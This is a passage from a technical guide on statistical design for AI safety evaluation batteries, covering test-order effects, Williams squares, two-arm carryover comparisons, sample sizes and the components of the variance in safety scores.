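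Shared orders cancel more of the error when the two models respond to A more similarly. If the second model gains 4 points after A instead of 8, the standard error is 0.6 points with shared orders and 1.4 with separate orders. If it loses 8 points, shared orders raise the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.5, because each imbalance pushes the two scores in opposite directions. This could happen in practice. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a history of refusals raised Llama-3.3-70B's safe rate on AgentHarm and lowered Qwen3-30B's.

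Shared orders are still the sensible default because they let the tester compare the models order by order, which would reveal any difference in how the models react. Balanced orders would remove the imbalance in either case.

### Restricted randomization

Restricted randomization means drawing at random from only those sets of orders that are balanced in some way. A simple version is to run each randomly drawn order and then its reverse, so that after any even number of runs, each test in a pair has come before the other equally often.

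A stronger version draws whole Williams squares. The tester keeps the pattern but makes a new random assignment of letters to tests for each square. Twelve runs of four tests would use three squares. Li and Ding used this version in their simulations.

The table shows how much error chance imbalance adds to the score of test C over 12 runs, as a standard error in points:

| Effect of earlier tests | Independent shuffles | Shuffles with their reverses | Williams squares with random labels |
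|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 8 points to every later test | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A adds 8 points to the next test only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and B each add 8 points to every later test, but never more than 8 together | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last row is the case where a single Williams square gave C an error of 6 points and D an error of 4, although the model did equally well on both. Repeating that square with the same labels would keep the 2-point gap. With new labels for each square, C and D have the same expected error of 5.3 points, and the gap between them shrinks as the tester adds squares.

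Whole squares have two drawbacks. The number of runs must be a multiple of the design's size, which is four runs for four tests but ten for five. The runs within a square also depend on each other, so with four tests, 12 runs provide only three independent draws for estimating the error. Independent shuffles are easier to manage when the tester can do many runs. In the invented battery, though, it takes 64 shuffled runs to reduce the chance imbalance to half a point, so squares are the better choice for a tester who can do only 8 or 12.

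The benefit may be smaller with real models. In the more favourable of Li and Ding's two simulated settings, the Williams design removed about a tenth of the variance in the difference between two items. Most of the remaining variance came from ordinary randomness in the verdicts.

### Sorted and interleaved items

An experiment in *AMEL* shows what can go wrong when items have fixed places in a conversation. Three small models each judged 21 items in a single conversation, with their own earlier answers in context. The experiment covered three subjects, two arrangements of the items and ten repetitions, for 3,780 calls in all.

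The sorted arrangement had seven clearly good items first, then seven borderline ones, then seven clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The other arrangement interleaved items with expected answers of "yes" and "no", and showed no significant trend. Temkit concludes that sorting lets a model's earlier answers reinforce themselves, and recommends against sorting.

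But position and item type change together in the sorted arrangement. The clearly bad items start at position 14, counting from zero, and a faultless judge would say "no" to all of them. The rank correlation between position and "no" answers was 0.86. A judge with no memory would produce 0.94 if it approved all the good items, none of the bad ones and each borderline item half the time. If it approved every borderline item, the correlation would be 0.82. The observed rise is therefore about what we'd expect without any order effect.

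Temkit concedes in an appendix that the design can't separate the two explanations. The same appendix has a more useful comparison, which sets the answers in each arrangement against the same model's answers to the same items in fresh conversations:

| Arrangement | Correlation of "no" with position | Mean bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 0.86 | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Interleaved | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.116 |

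On average, the sorted arrangement hardly moved the answers away from the fresh ones. The interleaved arrangement, which was meant to be the remedy, moved them by about 12 points. The average for the sorted items might hide opposite changes, such as good items gaining approvals and bad items losing them. The appendix doesn't break the scores down by position, so we can't rule this out, but clearly good and clearly bad items have little room to move in those directions.

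The order of the items mattered in this experiment, because the two arrangements used the same items and models and their mean scores differed significantly, by 10 points. Temkit describes the shift in the interleaved arrangement as a general move towards "no", but that direction is doubtful for the same reason as in the main experiment. If the bias score has the same formula here, the models became more willing to say "yes".

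Drawing a new random order for each repetition would have answered the original question. Each item would have come early in some conversations and late in others, so comparing early and late answers to the same item would have shown any drift without relying on item type.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to shuffle once and reuse the order. This often happens because a script resets the seed before every run, or a configuration file gives Inspect the same item-order seed each time. The log then shows the same order for every run, and the runs agree suspiciously well. In the invented battery, B would average either 80% or 88% depending on that single shuffle, no matter how many runs followed. Li and Ding exclude this case from their theory because, when a random order is reused for every batch, the averages settle on a value set by chance.

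The scores for B fall into two clusters, around 80% and 88%, and nobody can explain why without a log of the orders. The average is still usable, but the tester can't check how often A came before B or recover the isolated score from the runs in which B came first. Logging only the planned orders causes a similar problem if jobs ran in parallel or crashed, because the actual order may have been different.

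If each model is tested in a different set of orders, the differences between models will change when someone repeats the comparison with new shuffles. Readers can spot this mistake by comparing the logs, or by noticing that a report describes its orders as random without mentioning that the models shared them.

Reruns of failed jobs are harder to notice because software creates the problem automatically. When a tester retries a failed evaluation in Inspect, the framework keeps the items it has already completed, as UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains. It can also retry failures automatically across a whole set of evaluations and reuse finished items, according to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*. This saves money, but the failed items always run later than the rest and cluster at the end of the log.

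With fresh contexts, late reruns matter only if the service or the environment has changed in the meantime. Such reruns could still affect a fair number of items. Anthropic found that infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks in one coding test to fail, which would be up to 30 items in a test of 500. These failures aren't random, since they can depend on the agent's approach. On one task with tight memory limits, agents that began by installing large software libraries crashed, while agents that wrote leaner code could avoid the problem.

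To check whether the delay matters, the tester can rerun some items that worked the first time alongside the failed ones. If 30 items failed, the tester adds 30 randomly chosen successful ones and shuffles all 60 together. If the scores of the successful items clearly change, conditions have changed and the whole test needs repeating. Thirty items can reveal only a large change, so a tester who suspects a small one should rerun more.

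## Separating order effects from the model's behaviour, and what it costs

Balanced and random orders average an order effect over many sessions but don't show how large it is. To measure the effect, a tester has to run the same items with and without the earlier tests and compare the answers.

### The two-arm design

In a two-arm design, the model answers every item of test B twice, once in a fresh context and once after doing test A. The wording, the developer's instructions and the scoring stay the same, and the tester interleaves runs from the two arms so that any change in the service affects both.

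In the second arm, the tester starts each item of B from a fresh copy of the session saved after A, so that earlier items of B don't affect the comparison.

With 500 items, the invented battery might give these results:

| | Safe after A | Unsafe after A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in a fresh context | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Unsafe in a fresh context | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

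Of the 80 items whose verdict changed, 60 became safe and 20 became unsafe, which raises the safe rate from 80% to 88%. If A made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would happen about once in 100,000 tries. This calculation is McNemar's test, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that runs it on a table of item results.

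The 20 items that became unsafe are worth reading because they don't show up in the average. The changes may be due to chance, since a model often gives different answers to the same borderline item. Running the fresh arm twice would settle this. If about 20 items also go from safe to unsafe between two fresh runs, the original 20 are not evidence that A made any item less safe.

Earlier text can change many answers without making them less safe. *Beyond the Final Prompt* found that removing the conversation before a user's last message materially changed the answer in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. The last message often makes sense only with that conversation, so the answer given with it may simply be better. A two-arm safety test therefore has to score both answers for safety instead of counting how often they differ.

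The tester should also include some harmless requests in both arms because, as the refusal histories in SODA showed, a model can become safer by refusing everything. To account for this, *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, gives credit for a safe refusal in proportion to the agent's success on matching legitimate tasks. It also has a version in which the user completes an unrelated harmless task before attacking in the same conversation, so it provides a published example of a score after prior work.

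Finally, the items have to reach the model unchanged in both arms. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same 2,617 cases directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several agents. The scaffold that split tasks into parts lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points. But it usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and a variant that kept them recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. Software that trims or summarises a long session could also remove parts of a battery's items, so the tester should check the logged inputs before attributing a difference to the earlier tests.

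### Which comparison answers which question

Two arms, one with test B run first and one with B run after test A, show whether A changes B's score, but not whether the change comes from A itself or from B being second. Telling these apart requires a third arm, in which B follows neutral filler of about the same length as A.

| Question | Comparison | Result in the invented battery |
|---|---|---|
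| Does doing A first change B's score? | B after A, minus B in a fresh context | +8 points |
| Is there a position effect? | B after filler, minus B in a fresh context | 0 |
| Is there a carryover effect from A? | B after A, minus B after filler | +8 points |
| Do two models react differently to A? | The first comparison for one model, minus the same comparison for the other | +8 points if only one model reacts |

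The second and third comparisons depend on the filler being neutral. Even blank exchanges changed some models' safe rates in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, so it is sensible to try two very different fillers. If B scores the same after both, they are probably close to neutral.

Without filler, no set of orders can fully separate position from carryover. In the additive model from the section on Latin squares, suppose we add 3 points to every test's carryover and subtract 3 points from the effect of every position after the first. Every predicted score stays the same, so we can't tell the two versions apart, however much data we collect. We can still estimate the *difference* between two carryover effects. If the model scores 88% on B straight after A and 80% straight after C, both times with B in second place, then A and C affect B differently, whatever the effect of coming second.

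The fresh arm is just as necessary. Without it, Sandhan and colleagues would have missed the effect of earlier questions on the two GPT models, whose answers hardly changed with question order.

### Two models with the same isolated score

Suppose two models both score 80% on B in a fresh context. The first gains 8 points when A comes earlier in the session, and the second gains nothing. The difference between them depends on which score the tester uses:

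| Score on test B | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated score | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Average over the Williams design | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Average over the cyclic square | 86% | 80% | 6 |
| Score after A | 88% | 80% | 8 |

With a balanced design, the first model comes out 4 points ahead. Running more sessions would only make this result more certain.

One can argue that the 4 points are real behaviour. The models received the same items in the same orders, and only one became safer after the refusal test. That reaction is as much a property of the model as its isolated score is. *Beyond the Final Prompt* treats a request and its conversation as a single unit, which supports this reading.

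The argument for calling the 4-point gap error is that the tester's schedule determined how often A came first. The two models would have tied if the battery had left A out, and the gap would have been 8 points if every session had opened with A. Nobody who uses either model will present A, B, C and D in four balanced orders, so the gap reflects the battery at least as much as the models.

Both arguments are right, but they concern different quantities. The 4 points are entirely error if the report's claim is about users who open a new chat and ask one question, and exactly correct if it is about the average over those four orders. It is a mistake to publish them under the heading "resistance to flattery" without stating which claim they support.

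For this reason it is more useful to report the isolated score and the change separately than to report an average. A reader can then work out the score for any use. If a share *q* of the real sessions contain something like A before a request like those in B, the first model's expected safe rate is

80 + 8*q* points.

The balanced design sets *q* to 50%. In a product where *q* is 10%, the first model's lead would be only 0.8 points. The choice of *q* can also change which model looks safer. If the second model's isolated score were 82%, that model would be safer wherever *q* is below 25%, and the first model would be safer above 25%. Under the balanced design, the first model would lead by 2 points.

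Real models can react in opposite directions to the same change in conditions. When Gringras ran a sycophancy test through the scaffold that splits tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 18.8. Averaged over all six models, the scaffold changed the score by only about 2 points. The study is about scaffolds rather than test order, but its analysis is a good template for studying order effects because it directly tests whether models react differently and lists the change for each one.

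### How many responses the comparison needs

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two arms with independent responses, the number needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two safe rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. For a change from 80% to 88%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064, or about 325.

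| Safe rate after earlier tests, from 80% | Responses in each arm |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 325 |
| 72% | about 445 |
| 84% | about 1,440 |
| 76% | about 1,680 |

Detecting an order effect half as large takes roughly four times as many responses. Detecting a fall in the safe rate takes more responses than detecting a rise of the same size, because a fall brings the rate closer to 50%, where it varies more by chance. A tester who doesn't know the direction of the effect should plan for a fall.

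Showing that two models react differently takes even more responses, because all four arms contribute sampling error. If one model gains 8 points and the other gains nothing, the tester needs about 720 responses in each arm, or some 2,870 in all. Detecting the 8-point gain in one model takes about 650.

**Pairing** lowers these numbers. An item that is hard in a fresh context is usually hard after A too, and comparing each item with itself removes that shared difficulty. The saving depends on how many verdicts change:

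| Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Items needed to detect an 8-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | about 90 |
| 12% | 4% | about 190 |
| 17.6% | 9.6% | about 325 |

The last row is what we'd expect if an item's two answers were unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of responses needed there. The middle row matches the 500-item example above. Each item gets two responses, so 190 items require 380 responses instead of 650.

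Asking for several answers to each item also helps, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons. Miller wrote it for two models, but it works equally well for two arms:

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the effect to detect and *K* is the number of answers per item in each arm. The *σ*² terms measure how much repeated answers to the same item vary, and *ω*² measures how much the true effect varies between items. More answers per item shrink only the *σ*² terms. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 items, increasing the answers per item from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. More answers could never reduce it below about 6.6, because the variation between items remains.

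**Clustering** raises the numbers. Responses that share something, such as the same item or the same history, tend to resemble each other and so contain less information than independent ones. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of responses in a cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. In *AMEL*, 8,387 bias scores came from only 63 items, about 133 per item, with an ICC of 0.066. By Temkit's calculation they were worth about 870 independent scores.

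This effect can be much larger in a battery. If the tester runs test A once, saves the session, and starts all 500 items of B from copies of it, all 500 answers share one history. Even with an ICC of just 0.01, the multiplier is 6, and the 500 answers give only as much information as about 83 independent answers. If the tester instead runs A ten times and follows each run with 50 items of B, the multiplier is about 1.5, and the 500 answers in the second arm are equivalent to about 335 independent ones, four times as many.

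The tester also needs more responses when looking for an effect anywhere in the battery. Four tests form 12 ordered pairs, such as A then B. If no pair has an effect, checking each at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the 12 checks are independent. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the 325 responses per arm to about 570. Chandrahas's library includes Holm's procedure, which controls false alarms equally well and misses fewer real effects. The tester needs even fewer responses if they name one or two suspected pairs in advance and check only those.

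### Showing that order makes no difference

A non-significant result is not enough to show that the order doesn't matter. With 100 independent responses in each arm and a safe rate of 80% in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference is plus or minus 11 points, so the true difference could easily be 8 points.

Drug researchers have the same problem. Ocaña, Sánchez and Carrasco, in *Carryover negligibility and relevance in bioequivalence studies*, call a test for zero carryover useless. Failing to find carryover doesn't prove that there is none, and finding some doesn't show that it is large enough to matter. They recommend asking instead whether the carryover is small enough to ignore.

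An equivalence test answers that question. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be harmless, and then tries to rule out effects beyond it in either direction. In practice this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. If B's true safe rate is 80% in both arms, an 80% chance of success requires:

| Margin | Independent responses in each arm | Paired items, if 4% change in each direction |
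|---|---|---|
| ±8 points | about 430 | about 110 |
| ±4 points | about 1,710 | about 430 |
| ±2 points | about 6,850 | about 1,710 |

The margin should depend on the decision at stake. Ocaña and colleagues base theirs on how far carryover would raise the risk of wrongly approving a drug. For a battery, suppose B scores 91% in isolation and the developer requires 85%. An order effect of 6 points or more could reverse the decision, so the margin has to be smaller than that, and smaller still to allow for sampling error. The tester should fix the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards tends to be just wide enough to include the observed effect.

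Ocaña and colleagues couldn't turn this idea into a reliable test for realistic margins in drug trials, because patients differ so much that estimates of carryover are very imprecise. Testers of language models have less of this problem, since the same model can answer the same items in both arms.

Equivalence testing can show that a statistically significant effect is small, but the main risk is overlooking larger changes in individual models. In Gringras's test of six models, a step-by-step reasoning scaffold lowered the safe rate by 0.7 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.2). This effect is statistically significant but well inside the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance. A scaffold with a second agent as critic lowered the average by 0.6 points and also passed the equivalence test, but the changes for individual models ranged from −3.9 to +3.7 points. Someone who deploys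 only one of these models can't rely on the average, so an equivalence claim about order has to be made for each model separately.

### When the answers hardly vary

The most detailed audit of order effects between pairs of questions is Kang's, which put 18 pairs to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in both orders. For each question, the order effect is the probability of "yes" when it comes second minus the probability when it comes first. The order-sensitivity score adds the sizes of the two effects and ignores their signs:

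order-sensitivity score = |effect on question A| + |effect on question B|.

For the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, the score is 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15, out of a maximum of 2. Kang's 18 pairs ranged from 0 to 1.37, so some answers depended almost completely on the order.

Kang also wanted to test a regularity found in people. In 72 datasets, mostly from surveys, the chance that a person's two answers disagree is almost the same whichever question comes first. In the Gallup poll it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Only some theories of how people form judgments predict this equality, so testing for it might help explain order effects in models too.

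The model's answers were too certain for that. Kang called a pair saturated if more than half of its measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%, and 17 of the 18 pairs were. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent hardly helped, as 7 of the 8 pairs tried this way were also saturated. When nearly every answer is a firm yes or no, whether the equality holds depends on a few flipped answers, and very different explanations fit the data equally well.

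The numbers then mean little, as one pair of questions shows. In one order, the model answered "yes" to both with a probability of 39% and otherwise "no" to both. In the other order, it always answered "no" to both. The disagreement rate was therefore zero in both orders, as the equality predicts, although the order clearly mattered. The order-sensitivity score was 0.77, the average of 1.36 with one way of labelling the options with letters and 0.19 with the other.

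Kang's audit covers only one small model, which was restricted to one-letter answers, so it doesn't show that saturation is universal. But saturation is likely in safety tests, because developers train models to refuse clearly harmful requests every time. It affects a two-arm test in three ways.

First, when a model always responds to an item in the same way, repeating that item adds almost no information. A hundred identical refusals of one request count as one piece of evidence, so the tester needs to add different items.

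Second, a test can look unaffected by order because its items are too easy. Borderline items are more sensitive, but the tester has to choose them using a separate fresh run, because some items look borderline only by chance. Their scores would return to their usual level on the next run, and that change could be mistaken for an order effect. The result then applies to borderline items and will usually overstate the effect on the whole test.

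Third, the tester shouldn't create saturation by making the model always pick its most likely answer. If A lowers the chance of a safe answer from 95% to 60%, the model would still give the safe answer both times. Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, merely to reduce noise.

The order-sensitivity score tends to be too high when a tester estimates it from sampled answers, because chance differences add to it instead of cancelling out. For two tests with safe rates of 80%, 100 independent responses in each arm and no order effect, the expected score is about 9 points, which is more than the 8 points the invented battery would produce without sampling error. Kang avoided this by reading the probabilities directly from the model. A tester who can't do that should report the two signed effects with their confidence intervals.

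### Why not test for carryover first?

A tester might plan to check for an order effect before choosing the analysis. If there is no sign of one, the tester averages all the data from a balanced design. If there is, the tester uses only each test's scores from the runs where it came first, since no earlier test could have affected them. This seems prudent, and medical statisticians recommended the same procedure for decades.

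In a crossover trial, half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Grizzle proposed in 1965 that statisticians first test for carryover, at a lenient significance level of 10% or even 15% because the test is weak. If the result was significant, they would compare the drugs using only data from the first period. In 1989 Freeman examined the two stages as a single procedure and found that it gave far too many false positives.

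Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients, in which the drugs were equally good and there was no carryover. Testing at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives. Using both periods gave 50 and using only the first gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison was significant too.

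The reason is that both tests use the same first-period data. If chance puts sicker patients in one group, their totals over both periods will be worse, which looks like carryover, so the statistician discards the second period. That leaves a comparison between a sicker group and a healthier one, which makes the drug the sicker group took first look worse. Comparing each patient's results on the two drugs would have avoided the problem, but that requires the discarded second-period data.

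The same thing happens in a battery. Suppose four tests follow a Williams design, order has no effect, and the four runs have equal and independent errors. The tester compares B's score in first place with its average in the other three places, and uses only the first-place score if they differ significantly at the 10% level. When they do, the 95% interval around that score misses the true value about 37% of the time, because a significant difference usually means that the first-place score was unusually high or low. Over all cases, the error rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

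Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin (2004), in *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence*, argue that pre-testing is also biased with more than two treatments, and that always adjusting for carryover wastes a good deal of precision. The two-stage procedure is still used, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, warned against it more than 30 years after Freeman.

Only part of the medical advice transfers to language models. Senn and colleagues recommend neither testing nor adjusting for carryover, partly because two large series of drug studies suggested that it was absent or rare. Testers can't assume the same for an evaluation battery, given the effects researchers have measured. But Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, also concludes that the only defence is an adequate washout, the waiting time that lets a drug leave the body. A fresh context serves the same purpose without the wait,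 so testers have even less reason than doctors to rely on statistical correction.

The remedy is to choose the main score before the run and report it regardless of the order effect. The two-arm comparison then appears beside it as a separate finding.

### Choosing a design

The table compares the designs for batteries of 4, 5 and 10 tests. The number of test runs is a better guide to cost than the number of sessions, because a session contains one test in a fresh-context design and all of them in a balanced design. With 500 items per test, each run produces 500 responses. The figures are for one pass through each design and assume a reset before each test in the fresh-context design.

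| Design | Sessions for 4, 5 and 10 tests | Test runs | What it identifies | What stays confounded or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 10 | Each test's score after that exact history | The test's own level, its position and carryover |
| Fresh contexts | 4, 5, 10 | 4, 5, 10 | Isolated scores | Any effect of earlier work |
| Cyclic square | 4, 5, 10 | 16, 25, 100 | Averages with position balanced | Carryover, which falls unequally on the tests |
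| Williams design | 4, 10, 10 | 16, 50, 100 | Averages with position and adjacent pairs balanced; differences in carryover, if it reaches only the next test | Position and average carryover; effects of several tests together |
| Random orders | Any number *R* | 4*R*, 5*R*, 10*R* | The average over all orders, approximately | Chance imbalance when *R* is small |
| All orders | 24, 120, 3,628,800 | 96, 600, 36,288,000 | The exact average over all orders; effects of several tests together | Position and average carryover |
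| Fresh contexts plus one sequence | 5, 6, 11 | 8, 10, 20 | Isolated scores and the total effect of that sequence on each test | Position and carryover; which earlier test was responsible |

In the squares, the full set of orders and most large sets of random orders, every test comes first in at least one session, so these designs also give an isolated score for each test.

On a small budget, fresh contexts should come first. For four tests of 500 items, they need 2,000 responses, compared with 8,000 for a Williams design, and they give the isolated scores directly. If there is money for one more measurement, the best use is to run the test most likely to affect a decision a second time, after the kind of work the model will do in deployment. That adds 500 responses and the cost of producing several histories. If about 16% of the verdicts change between the two runs and the shared histories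 add little clustering, 500 paired items have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 percentage points.

A tester who has to keep all the tests in one session can't use this plan. With four or ten tests, a Williams design needs no more sessions than a cyclic square and is better balanced. With five tests, it needs twice as many sessions. A tester who can run only five could use the cyclic square, report B's score in every order, and avoid ranking the tests by their averages.

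## Which variance estimates to report

If a battery report gives test B a safe rate of 80%, readers need to know how much that figure might change if the tester repeated the evaluation. That depends on what changes in the repeat, which could be the model's random sampling, the items, the order of the tests or the judge. A published margin of error often covers only one of these, and many publications give no margin. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

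### Standard errors and clusters

The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would have over many repetitions, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large. For *n* independent items that are each either safe or unsafe, Miller gives the formula

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the safe rate. For B, with *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 500, the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin is 3.5 points either side.

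The formula fails near 100%, where many safety scores lie. If all 500 answers are safe, it gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For the same 500 answers, the Wilson interval is 99.2% to 100%. Bowyer et al. also found the usual intervals too narrow in small tests. With 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

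A bigger problem is that items often come in groups. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore uses a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)).

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same group, *s̄* is the overall mean, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. When items in a group tend to score on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

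Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats each question in several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

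Answers from one session form a cluster, just as answers to questions about one passage do, because they share a context that can shift them together. Running A earlier in the session raised the chance of a safe answer to B's items by an average of 8 percentage points, and averaging over those items can't remove that shared shift.

The clustered formula can't detect this shift when there is only one session. All the items are then in a single cluster, so their deviations from the mean add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of practically zero. Having a few sessions helps, but Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small samples.

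When every session runs the same items, the tester needs to estimate both the variation between items and the variation between orders. If the tester averages each item over eight sessions and then applies the simple formula, the result leaves out the variation between orders. Clustering by session includes that variation but leaves out the variation between items.

### The parts of the error

The error of a battery score has five parts:

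- **Items.** Another 500 requests of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder.
- **Repeats.** The model may answer the same item differently next time.
- **Orders.** A different order may raise or lower the whole test.
- **Item-by-order interaction.** Some items react to the order more than others do.
- **Judge.** Another judge may be stricter, either overall or on particular answers.

Leaving the judge aside for now, suppose the model answers each of *n* items *K* times in each of *R* random orders. The variance of the mean score is

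σ²(items)/*n* + σ²(orders)/*R* + σ²(item-by-order)/(*nR*) + σ²(repeats)/(*nRK*).

| Part | Shrinks with more items | With more orders | With more repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes | No | No |
| Orders | No | Yes | No |
| Item-by-order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeats | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With one order and one answer per item, every part except the order part is divided by 500, and together they make up the 1.8 points from the simple formula. B's order standard deviation is 4 points, so the true standard error is

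√(1.8² + 4²) = 4.4 points.

Adding items can't fix this, because the error would still be 4.0 points with 10,000 items. But if the tester draws eight random orders and divides the 500 items among them, the error falls to √(1.8² + 4²/8) = 2.3 points without requiring more answers to B. The tests that precede B have to stay at full length, because a shortened test A might affect B less.

In this example, with one random order and 500 items, the 95% interval from the simple formula contains the average over all orders, 84%, only about 30% of the time. With 2,000 items, that falls to less than 1%, because the interval narrows around either 80% or 88%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern when language models judged real conversations. Simple 95% intervals covered the average over several judges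 and prompt wordings reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

### Projecting the error of a design

If the tester estimates each part in a small pilot, the formula can predict the error of any design. Suppose the pilot gives these variances for a single answer to B, in squared percentage points: 600 for items, 16 for orders, 40 for item-by-order and 688 for repeats. They add up to 1,344, which is the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe answer when the average safe rate is 84%. The table shows different ways to spend 4,000 answers:

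| Items | Random orders | Repeats in each order | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 8 | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 8 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 250 | 16 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Spending the whole budget on items or repeats wastes most of it. Going from 8 orders to 16 doesn't help either if it means halving the number of items. The table counts only answers to B, so it leaves out the earlier tests, which have to be run again for each extra order.

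The pilot needs at least two answers per item in each order. With only one, the tester can't measure the variation between repeats, as Anand points out, or separate it from the item-by-order variance. The repeats also have to be newly generated. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models had saved earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeated calls initially returned an identical copy. The repeat variance appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

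Similar limits appear wherever a study has many items but few conditions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks ranked models. Most of the models had run in only a few scaffolds. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because the remaining uncertainty came from which scaffolds the benchmark happened to include. A battery with thousands of items run in only one order has the same weakness.

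### These items or items like them

The claim determines how much of the item part belongs in the margin. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The two can have the same estimate but different margins, because only the margin for generalized accuracy has to allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

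The distinction extends naturally to orders. With the pilot variances above, 500 items and eight random orders, B's score of 84% has four possible standard errors:

| The claim is about | These eight orders | All possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 items | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Items like these | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

Safety reports usually need the bottom row, because users' requests will differ from the 500 in the test. Rerunning everything unchanged gives the smallest estimate. Messing notes that several well-known agent benchmarks publish error estimates of this kind, and that OpenAI warns that its resampling method can make intervals too narrow.

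Tests with the same average score can also differ in what causes their error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. The models answered each question about simple tables more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating questions would therefore reduce error more on the logic task, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table task.

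### Why a Williams design needs its own analysis

The formula above assumes that the orders are a random sample. The orders in a Williams design are chosen to balance each other, so treating them as random gives the wrong error estimate.

In the invented battery, B's Williams average of 84% has no error from the choice of orders, but the formula for random orders would still add 4²/4 = 4 squared points to the variance. With 500 items in each session, the formula would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of the correct 1.2.

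Balance also distorts the estimate of the order variance. The four scores for B (88%, 80%, 80% and 88%) have a sample variance of 21.3 squared points, a third more than the true 16. Four random orders would give 16 on average, because some sets of four would be less evenly split.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows a similar effect in real data on the order of answer options. It measures the flip rate, which is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. Four balanced orders gave a flip rate 7.2% higher, in relative terms, than four random ones. Testing the four balanced orders still identified only 76.9% of the questions whose result changed across all possible orders, so a question whose result stays the same across a balanced set may still be sensitive to order.

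There are two reasonable ways to analyse a Williams design. The simpler is to treat the orders as fixed. The margin of error then covers variation across items and repeats, and the tester reports the spread between orders separately to describe how much B depends on what came before. The other way is to run several squares with new random labels and treat each square's average as one observation. This also shows whether non-additive effects make the averages differ, but it needs many sessions.

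### How poorly a few orders measure order variance

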